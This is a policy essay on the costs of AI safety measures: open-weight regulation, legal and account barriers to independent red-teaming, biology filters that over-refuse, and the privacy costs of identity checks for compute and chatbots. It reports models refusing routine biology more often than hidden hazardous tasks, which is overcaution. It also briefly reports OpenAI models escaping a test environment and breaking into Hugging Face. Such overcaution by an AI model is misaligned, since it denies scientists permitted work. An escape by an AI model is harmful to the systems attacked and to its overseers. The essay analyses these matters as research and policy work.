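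Nvidia's original copy of the letter had 25 signatories, and Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 had signed. OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic did not. Both sides have clear commercial interests. Wider use of open models could increase chip sales (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*), while cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). The letter names no release that regulation has stopped, so the number of signatories shows that many companies fear a chilling effect but doesn't measure its size.

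An incident that same month gave the signatories a better argument. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it ran open models on its own machines. The refusal was a drawback of relying on hosted models in an emergency. Developers could make such refusals less likely by giving verified defenders fuller access, though a victim might not have time to apply.

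In a statement from Anthropic a few days after the letter, Amodei denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he rejected the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. He thinks that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

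Critics suspect that such tests would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good" and points out that it has never released an open-weight model. The suspicion is reasonable if passing requires safeguards that survive modification, because few open models could meet that standard today. It is weaker if the tests measure marginal risk, since most open models could probably pass while they trail the frontier. Amodei cites early research on training methods that might make open weights safer, but he does not define the pass mark, which would mostly determine the size of the chilling effect.

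The US government has so far chosen a voluntary review, set up by an order Trump signed in June 2026. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that officials were leaving room for further steps. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), negotiations over limits on Chinese models are proceeding separately. The administration had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few hosts could safely give that guarantee, so many would probably drop harmless models along with risky ones.

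An article in Tech Policy Press argues for a firmer rule, on the grounds that a ban on models that fail a safety assessment could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, where most people would get or run them. This would make a dangerous model harder to find, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded or stop hosts abroad from offering it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. If only American developers had to test their models, they and their users would face delays, while anyone could still download a comparable Chinese model.

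## Effects on academic and independent research

Many people who are good at finding flaws in AI models do not work for the companies that build them. Outside researchers have shown, for example, that customers can remove a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. Red-teaming looks much like an attack in a developer's monitoring system, so measures that stop attackers can also stop researchers.

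Most hidden downsides of safety measures come in exchange for safety, and matter most if the risk turns out to be small. Obstructing testers also does harm if AI is dangerous, because fewer people are looking for the dangers. If AI isn't dangerous, scientists have lost useful tools with no gain in safety.

Complaints that AI safety measures hinder research often mix documented losses, such as closed accounts and refused requests, with feared ones, such as projects that someone might have started under less restrictive rules. The feared losses are much harder to count.

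### Terms of service and suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of service for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of what red teams do, such as jailbreaking. A company could enforce these terms by closing a researcher's account, and only three of the seven appeared to have an appeals process. Because researchers use the same accounts for their other work, they could lose several projects over one risky experiment.

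Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning and did not refund his fees, which came to hundreds of dollars. His loss is documented, but it arose from a copyright dispute. A company afraid of lawsuits would have had reason to ban Southen even if it had no safety policy, so his case is poor evidence of the costs of safety measures.

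The losses may be wider. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder attacks than they would have liked, delaying work, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is skewed, since it leaves out anyone who was put off entirely. The accounts may therefore understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because Longpre's team spoke mostly to colleagues and was arguing for a remedy.

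Some 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited this number in a letter to the US Copyright Office as evidence of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The number is evidence that the fear is common, but it doesn't show that any of the signatories gave up research.

### Hacking and copyright law

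Two American laws add to the fear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking because of how it had tested the company's models. Although the Times was an opponent in court rather than an academic, the argument could easily alarm a university's lawyers.

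Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for bias and harmful outputs. The Office refused, although the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which it must consult, supported the idea.

The U.S. Copyright Office's reasons, set out in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were mostly about causation. The Office accepted that the research probably didn't infringe copyright, but the researchers had to show that section 1201 was hindering it. They had listed account logins, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and the model's own safeguards as locks. The Office replied that a person who logs in with a valid password hasn't broken a lock, even if they opened the account after a ban and intend to violate the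 terms of service, and that slowing down requests to stay within a rate limit is closer to compliance than to evasion. The researchers also hadn't shown that getting past a model's safeguards legally counts as circumvention.

The Office saw companies' control over their own services as the real obstacle. An exemption would have left them just as free to close accounts. The Office cited Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

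The ruling was better news for researchers than the refusal suggests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding that common research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. That finding makes one of the feared losses look smaller. But courts can read the statute differently, and the Office said it was not approving of the conduct. An exemption from section 1201 also wouldn't protect researchers from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

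The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The next round of exemptions is under way, with first comments due on December 7, 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)). A new request for AI research would meet the same objection unless its supporters could point to work that section 1201 itself had blocked.

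### Filters that refuse ordinary biology

The clearest documented losses come from filters that developers put in front of hosted models to block dangerous requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Each combination received 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that the agent could identify as a toxin only by examining an attached file.

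Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the filter, before the model had processed the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

The comparison is somewhat tilted against the filters. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of them, so a filter that relies only on wording was bound to do badly. They also don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe, only that refusing them is stricter than what scientific journals require. Several of the team work for biotechnology companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals. Still, a filter that blocks antivenom research and lets a hidden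 toxin through hinders scientists without adding much safety.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, who also work for a company in the field, used a tighter design in *RefusalBench* (2026). They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set kept the task the same and changed only the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism on the government's list of dangerous agents. The 19 models tested received identical prompts, and their outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

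Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at separating dangerous targets from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this, although it ranked seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions of Claude, and no better at catching the dangerous cases.

Refusals are especially disruptive when an agent performs a long series of steps, because one refusal can end the whole job. If each of five steps has an independent 10% chance of refusal, the agent will finish about 59% (0.9^5) of its runs. In practice, the steps of a project tend to share trigger words, so most projects would finish, but the few on toxins or pathogens would fail almost every time.

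Neither benchmark measured how much research was lost. A biologist refused by one model can try another, and refusal rates vary so widely that at least one will usually help. The biologist may then lose only an afternoon's work or have to use a weaker tool. Refusals also did not stop Hugging Face's investigation after the July 2026 attack. Its staff used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own as a fallback, but did not ask for the safeguards to be removed.

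Better filters could also reduce the loss. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, found that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more ordinary biology questions. Over-refusal therefore depends on the particular filter, and biological safety does not make it unavoidable.

### Access for approved partners

A developer can also loosen its filters for people it trusts. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform serving verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a chatbot open to everyone. This would restore much of the biology help that researchers have lost, but the developer would decide who counts as a scientist.

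That is a worse problem for someone who wants to test the model than for someone who just wants to use it. A company has no commercial reason to refuse a cancer laboratory, but it may prefer not to admit a critic. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, and without an answer they couldn't appeal. An impression is weak evidence of favouritism, and the team suggested that companies might instead have assigned too few staff to a backlog of applications.

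Admission rules also determine which kinds of outsider get in. A cautious programme might well require a university affiliation, which would exclude people like Southen. Requiring identity documents would raise privacy problems. Rules based on the proposed experiment would be fairer, but someone competent would have to read the proposals.

### Closed models and closed data

Security measures can limit research even after a developer gives researchers access to a model. Academics told the U.S. Copyright Office that companies had changed or retired models mid-study and had cut off access to logits, the numerical scores used to select a model's next word. Researchers use these scores to explain a model's behavior. Developers can have security reasons for such limits, but logits also help rivals copy a model, so the whole loss should not be attributed to safety.

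Secrecy also makes studies of safeguards harder to check. Wintermute and colleagues released only two of their 107 tasks, as is normal for hazardous biology. The headline finding depends on the 61 routine tasks really being routine, which outsiders can't easily check. Weidener and colleagues published all 141 of their prompts, so a sceptic can rerun the test.

### What a university biology group would need

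Suppose a university group wants to find out whether a hosted model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It has to ask hazardous questions many times, disguised in different ways, and compare the answers with what a search engine provides. The filter would block many of these questions, and under ordinary terms of service the group could lose its account within days. The group would learn how good the filter is, but it would need the developer's cooperation to learn what the model would do if somebody got past the filter or stole the weights.

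Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping them confidential for up to 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. The safe harbour would reassure the university's lawyers, but it wouldn't restore the group's account, let the group past the filter, or protect anyone from criminal charges.

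A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company promises not to penalise good-faith research and offers an independent appeal if it does so by mistake. The company could also let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give out its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

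The Asterisk statement by the two opposing camps endorses safe harbours for independent researchers, but leaves open whether they should cover suspensions as well as lawsuits. A safe harbour that covers only lawsuits would help the biology group very little.

Longpre and colleagues argue that their scheme would not help malicious users, because protection depends on conduct that others can judge afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits and for research on bias or plagiarism, but much less so for biology, where an impostor who obtains dangerous instructions will keep them even after losing the protection. Developers also ought to watch for persistent rephrasing of hazardous questions, so a promise to leave such accounts alone would weaken a real defence. The biology group should therefore get approval before it starts, work through a monitored account, and have a specialist review its results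 before publication. That would delay the work and favour universities that already have biosafety committees, but these drawbacks seem reasonable for this kind of research.

Funding addresses a different part of the problem, the cost of computing. Developers already donate credits through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Publicly funded computers would also let researchers study open-weight models, which requires no company's permission. That is one reason so much red teaming used Meta's Llama models, but tests on Llama can't show whether another company's filter works.

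A legal duty to admit outside testers would go further than a voluntary promise. Neither the external evaluations in the EU Code nor the Illinois audits give the biology group a right to apply. Lawmakers could require large developers to publish admission criteria, answer applications by a deadline and explain refusals. If a developer received 200 applications a year and spent ten hours on each, the reviews would take 2,000 hours and cost $400,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier for specialist time. Supervising approved projects would add to that.

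Developers might still resist, because under the state laws an outsider's discovery could expose a broken promise and lead to a fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" for a similar problem, which lowers penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Extending this to flaws that outsiders report would give companies less reason to keep outsiders away.

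Safe harbours are closer to no-regret, in the climate-policy sense, than most AI measures are. Even if catastrophic risk proves negligible, independent testers will still find privacy leaks, bias and security holes, and customers benefit when developers fix them. The exception is research on hazards like those the biology group studies, where a carelessly designed safe harbour could do serious harm if the models are as dangerous as the group suspects.

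## Privacy costs of identity checks for compute and model access

Some governments and AI companies want to check the identities of people who rent computing power or use advanced models, so that they can trace or block anyone who misuses either. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. The checks create records of passports, faces and home addresses, which someone has to keep secure even if AI turns out to be harmless.

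### From a company's name to its owner

Suppose an unknown company asks to rent 20,000 AI chips for three months. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting the banks' duties to customers like this one. The cloud provider would go through roughly six steps:

1. Collect the company's identity, including its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors.
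2. Verify these details against government registries.
3. Find the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% share, so the provider needs her name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number.
4. Keep records of the decision to grant or refuse access.
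5. Watch for warning signs, such as a customer who said it would run an existing model but whose usage looks like the training of a new one.
6. Report customers who match a profile that the government considers high-risk, for instance because nobody can tell where their money comes from.

The third step has an obvious gap. If five people own 20% each, the provider has to identify them only if they also exercise "substantial control". Criminals have long hidden from banks behind shell companies, and the US Treasury responded with a register of company owners. But in March 2025 it exempted American companies, so the register is little help to a provider trying to find out who owns a Delaware shell company.

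### A threshold that spares almost everyone

Egan and Heim wanted to use identity checks to close the gap in export controls that let Chinese customers rent advanced American chips through the cloud. They opposed a ban on renting because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but a seller can't take back a chip. They also thought the checks would alert the government to new frontier developers and make it harder for a rogue AI system to rent computing power.

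Their main answer to worries about privacy was a high threshold. The checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computation as the training of a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4, and in 2023 that meant "a handful of models". The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data, because it already bills by the chip-hour. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, a common outside estimate, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the threshold is

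(2 × 10^25) / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 14 million chip-hours

or about $28 million at $2 an hour. A scientist who rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, about 2,400 times less.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further, proposing that providers keep records, verify what large customers are doing and sometimes cut off those who break the rules. In many cases, a provider would give information to the government only after a violation or a legal demand such as a warrant. Heim and colleagues accept that reporting duties invite misuse and government overreach, but argue that the problem is smaller at the frontier because the customers there are companies, while privacy laws such as the GDPR mostly protect individuals.

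That is only partly right, since a beneficial owner's home address and ID number are personal data. But the scheme would expose the details of perhaps a few hundred people, most of them wealthy investors or executives who have already given the same information to a bank. This is about as close to a low-regret identity check as anyone has proposed. Its benefit may also be modest, because a provider signing a $28 million contract usually knows a lot about its customer already. The checks would help most when the customer is a front for someone else.

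As with the frontier laws, keeping the threshold high is the harder problem. Egan and Heim expected more developers to cross a fixed threshold as training runs grew, and thought that more efficient training might require a lower one. A customer who rented chips for a run like DeepSeek V3's would have used only about a sixth of the computation in the example above. Customers can also split a large job among several providers, as bank customers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. To detect this, providers would have to collect and share information about customers below the threshold, whom it was meant to exempt.

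### The Commerce Department's wider net

The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out a much broader plan, under which cloud companies would have had to verify every foreign customer, however little computing power they rented.

The proposal combined executive orders from two presidents, according to National Law Review (2024). Trump's order of January 2021 targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks and switched to new ones before investigators could track them. Biden's order of October 2023 added AI, calling for cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check identities too. The reporting requirement depended on the size of the model, but the identity checks did not, because they came from the order about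 hackers, who don't need many chips.

The definition of a covered service was correspondingly broad and included almost any rented processing, storage or networking on which customers could run their own software, even free trials. The Department of Commerce also listed proxy services (which relay a user's internet traffic), content delivery networks (which store copies of websites near their visitors) and the servers that translate web addresses into numbers. The definition excluded companies that only register domain names.

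A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so it would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses from everyone, including Americans. It would then have verified the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The department believed that many providers already collected this information, but companies had told it in an earlier consultation that practices varied and that the usual minimum was an email address and a means of payment.

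A foreign hacker could also claim to be American. The department asked the public whether the data would be good enough to tell foreigners from Americans, and what else providers should collect if it wasn't. The harder a government tries to catch false claims like this, the closer it comes to verifying everybody. The proposal left out national identification numbers, which the department considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Providers would have kept their verification records until two years after a customer last used or closed the account.

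The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, though most of them probably don't sell cloud services. It also assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year, and that each check would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39.

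The number of accounts looks far too low for the four companies that the department said dominated the market. At $39 a check, a provider that opened 500,000 covered accounts a year would pay $19.5 million, though a large provider would automate the work and probably pay much less per check. Neither figure includes the customers' time or any value for their privacy. The department could not put a value on the benefits either. If lost privacy is valued at zero, preventing two $100 million attacks a year would cover the rule's cost at the high estimate.

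i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to businesses, to users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive information, and ultimately to national security. Respondents to the earlier consultation generally supported identity checks, and many wanted them to cover a broad range of services, but some predicted that skilled attackers would evade the checks, and others that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States. Heim and colleagues, who support KYC for frontier developers, warned in a footnote that some measures under discussion might be too broad and violate confidentiality.

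The department has not finalised the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists as proposed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. A future version of the rule based only on the 2021 order would keep the identity checks, which have no computing threshold, but lose the reports on AI training. It would intrude on privacy nearly as much as the current proposal but have little to do with the risk from advanced AI.

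Cloud companies still have a reason to investigate some customers. In May 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned that providers may need a licence if they know that a Chinese company's model is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Kharon reported. This gives a provider grounds to ask about a large training run, but not to demand a passport from someone renting a small server.

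### Passports for chatbots

AI companies have started checking identities on their own initiative. OpenAI introduced a check for organisations using its application programming interface (API) in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Developers use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use, Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*.

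OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes a wider system, in which the company may check a person, a business or both before granting access to certain models, features or programmes. A person being checked photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Those who fail keep the access they already have.

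Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the triggers as access to "certain capabilities", routine platform integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. Users cannot tell from this list which request or feature will require them to show a passport.

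Both companies have used the same outside verifier, Persona. Anthropic names Persona and says it holds the ID and selfie, which Anthropic can view when needed, for example to review an appeal. OpenAI's help page names no verifier, but a support reply in the forum thread *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI* refers to Persona's check. axinc-ai's *OpenAI API Organization Authentication* shows developers each screen of the check, including one that asks them to consent to the processing of biometric information. Persona also extracts a template of the user's facial geometry for Anthropic's checks, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026).

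Anthropic promises not to train models on this data or share it for marketing. It says it decides how long the data is kept, but neither its help page nor OpenAI's gives a retention period. Users therefore have to judge the risk without knowing how long their passport photo will be kept.

These checks reach many more kinds of people than a threshold for frontier training would. They may also link a legal name to more revealing material, since a chatbot account can contain questions about the user's health, politics or marriage, while a cloud provider's billing records contain chip-hours. Storing the passport on another company's servers helps if someone breaks into only one of the two companies, but Anthropic can still match the person to the account.

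### Four ways to lose privacy

A breach occurs when outsiders get the data without permission. The harm can last for years, because a victim can change a password in a minute but can't change a face. Several companies that collected identity documents have already exposed them:

- In June 2024, 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, which verified users for companies such as TikTok and Uber, had been online for more than a year. They opened a system with links to images of people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.
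- In July 2025, intruders took about 72,000 images from Tea, a dating-safety app for women. About 13,000 were selfies and photo IDs that users had submitted for verification. The app had told users that it would delete verification selfies.
- In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed through a customer-service contractor. They had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

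In two of these cases the weak point was an outside contractor, and OpenAI and Anthropic also use outside contractors for their checks. None of the cases involved Persona or an AI safety rule. When OpenAI announced its check, a developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that users' biometric data would be sold off whenever a partner went bankrupt or got hacked.

Identity records can be used for surveillance even if they never leak, because the authorities can ask for them. The Department of Commerce chose its two-year retention period so that law enforcement could obtain the records, and Anthropic's promise of confidentiality makes an exception for valid legal processes. A record that lets police identify someone who used a model to plan an attack, which society may well want, would also let them identify someone who asked about abortion in a place that prosecutes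 it.

Secondary use occurs when a company uses data for a purpose other than the one it gave. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in 2022 for targeting advertising with telephone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries about such use among Claude users. Anthropic rules out advertising. In one place it says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but in another it adds "to meet our legal and safety obligations", which could cover much more.

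Loss of anonymity can do harm even if the data stays secure and nobody misuses it. A journalist studying leaked documents may avoid a model that requires her to identify herself, because she can't be sure who will see the record later. The Commerce proposal would have been especially hard on dissidents abroad who rent small foreign servers and proxies to get round censorship, because as foreigners they would have had to prove their identity. A promise from an American company would not reassure someone whose own government might hack or infiltrate it. This harm is the easiest to leave out of an estimate of the harm from identity checks, because breach reports don't cover work that people were afraid to do.

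### What banks get for their money

Banks have checked identities for decades, so their record is the best available evidence on what such checks achieve. Banks spend heavily on these checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

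In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules had affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He also calculated that banks and other businesses spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recovered from criminals. If these estimates are even roughly right, a government should consider carefully whether to copy the system.

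Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that there were no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, or of most of the harms the rules are supposed to prevent. Pol's 0.1% depends on such an estimate. His hundred-to-one ratio is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't require one, but it counts only recovered money as a benefit, and bank checks may also deter crimes or help the police solve them. Defenders of the rules still lack the data, after several decades, to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

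Enforcement also changes both the benefits and the drawbacks of a rule. For the first 13 years of the main American law, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and banks largely ignored it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed many more reports and their customers became more evasive. A KYC rule for computing power might seem to have few drawbacks in its early years only because few companies were complying with it.

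For AI, the number of people checked matters more than the price of each check. The cost of catching one malicious customer is

c / (f × d)

where c is the cost per check, f is the share of customers who are malicious, and d is the chance that the check catches them. Take the Commerce Department's $39 and suppose that one customer in a million is planning something terrible and that the check catches half of these. Each catch then costs $78 million and requires two million people to identify themselves. Now suppose a provider checks only customers above the frontier threshold, spends $10,000 on each, and one in 50 is a front. With the same detection rate, each catch costs $1 million and requires 100 checks.

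These shares are guesses, and d could be much lower than half, since a determined attacker can buy a stolen identity or pay someone to open an account. The comparison still favours narrow checks unless small customers are nearly as likely as large ones to do serious harm. That may be true of hacking, and of biological research with a publicly hosted model, where the danger depends on what a person asks, not how many chips they rent.

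Unlike most AI safety measures, identity checks may stop ordinary fraud and hacking, which will be a problem even if AI never causes a catastrophe. OpenAI's limit of one account per person makes a ban more effective, because a banned user needs another person's ID to return. The argument that broad checks are a low-regret measure would have to rest on benefits like these, which neither the companies nor the Commerce Department has measured.

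### Reducing the privacy cost

The simplest remedy is to check fewer people. A cloud rule could exempt customers below a computing threshold, and a model developer could ask for ID only when someone wants a specific hazardous capability. A provider can also judge customers by their behaviour instead of their identity. The Commerce proposal would have let providers apply for an exemption from the identity rules if they followed security practices that deterred abuse. Such an exemption would protect the anonymity of honest customers, but investigators would learn less about an attacker.

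Deleting records sooner limits breaches. In a steady state, the expected yearly loss is

A × T × p × h

where A is the number of people checked each year, T is how many years their records last, p is the yearly chance that a breach exposes the whole store, and h is the harm per person. If a company checks a million people a year and keeps their documents for five years, a 1% chance of a breach and a harm of $100 each give an expected loss of $5 million a year. If it deletes the documents after 30 days, the loss falls to about $82,000. The saving is real only if the company actually deletes them, as Tea's users found out.

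However, deleting identity records can hinder investigators, who may not discover an attack until months after the customer has gone. This is why the Commerce Department wanted companies to keep records for two years. A company could compromise by deleting the selfie and passport image immediately and keeping only a name and a note that the check succeeded. That would make a breach much less harmful, but it would not protect a dissident who is afraid of being named.

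Privacy-preserving credentials could help the dissident more. A trusted issuer would examine her passport once and put a signed credential on her phone. When an AI company asked for proof, the phone would prove mathematically that it held a valid credential, without revealing her name. It could also give each company a different code, which would stay the same whenever she returned. The company could then ban her and recognise her if she came back, but it could not look up who she was or compare her activity with another company's records.

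This would suit model access, where a company mainly needs to keep banned users out. It would suit frontier training less well, because export controls depend on knowing exactly who the customer and its owners are. The issuer would also need to be someone the dissident trusts, which rules out her own government. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is ready for it, since both reject digital IDs, including mobile driver's licences, and insist on a photograph of the physical document.

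## Users shut out or driven elsewhere by identity checks

Some people will refuse to photograph a passport for an AI company, and others have no document that the company accepts. Many of them will use something else instead. This is a form of displacement, in which users or activity move to providers, countries or tools that a rule does not cover. The provider that checks identities loses honest customers, and the authorities may no longer be able to monitor people who leave to avoid detection.

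Displacement takes three forms, each with its own cause and its own evidence.

| | Who moves | Why | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Lawful users who could pass the check | They find it slow or intrusive, and a rival does not ask | More departures among users asked for ID than among similar users who were not |
| Evasion | People the check is meant to stop | They expect to fail it, so they use an intermediary or a provider that does not check | Investigations that trace forbidden use to a hidden customer |
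| Refusal | Lawful users who bring in little money | Checking them costs the provider more than it earns from them | Rejections concentrated among small customers or particular countries, with no matching record of abuse |

### Switching to a provider that does not ask

When the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024, those customers had few alternatives to American providers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the $180 billion market for rented computing infrastructure. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu competed with them in some markets, especially in the Global South. Allison and Triolo also warned that a unilateral American rule could strengthen European politicians who wanted certification schemes to favour local cloud companies. Customers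 might then leave because of their own government's policy, even if they did not object to the check.

A group of French AI experts had the opposite worry. They told President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development in other countries. That would happen only if customers found it hard to switch. The department never finalised the rule, so nobody knows which prediction was right.

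People who use AI models have more alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models were winning over users around the world. Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3* reports that demand for Kimi K3 was so strong that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within two days. But these gains are poor evidence that identity checks drive users elsewhere. Fortune attributes them to lower cost and greater efficiency. Liu quotes an analyst who says many organisations like to run open models themselves because they keep control of sensitive data. This reason is closer to a worry about privacy, but it would apply even if no American company asked for ID.

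Supply restrictions also complicate the comparison. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a developer there who chooses Kimi isn't avoiding a passport check. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before K3 appeared. That might reasonably have led customers anywhere to look for a supplier outside US control.

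AI companies could use their own records to separate these effects. OpenAI, for example, could compare customers who were asked for ID with customers of similar size, country and spending who were not, and count how many in each group left over the next three months. Price changes and regional bans should affect both groups about equally. If 8% of the customers asked for ID left, compared with 5% of the others, the check would account for about three of the eight percentage points.

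Switching to an open-weight model also takes money and skill. Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 connected server chips to host K3 (Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). Even at $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $92,000 a month. A freelancer avoiding a passport check would have to use a smaller model or pay another company to host K3. A business that could afford to host it would probably rent the chips from a cloud provider, which might also ask for identification.

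### What the Kimi K3 case shows about evasion

Someone who expects to fail a check can buy from a careless reseller, have a front company sign the contract, or rent computing power abroad from a provider that doesn't check identities. The best-known allegation of renting abroad is a White House assertion, cited by Fist and colleagues, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand.

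The White House's own wording was weaker. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not mention K3 or a cloud service in that sentence. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026) noted that Kratsios published no evidence.

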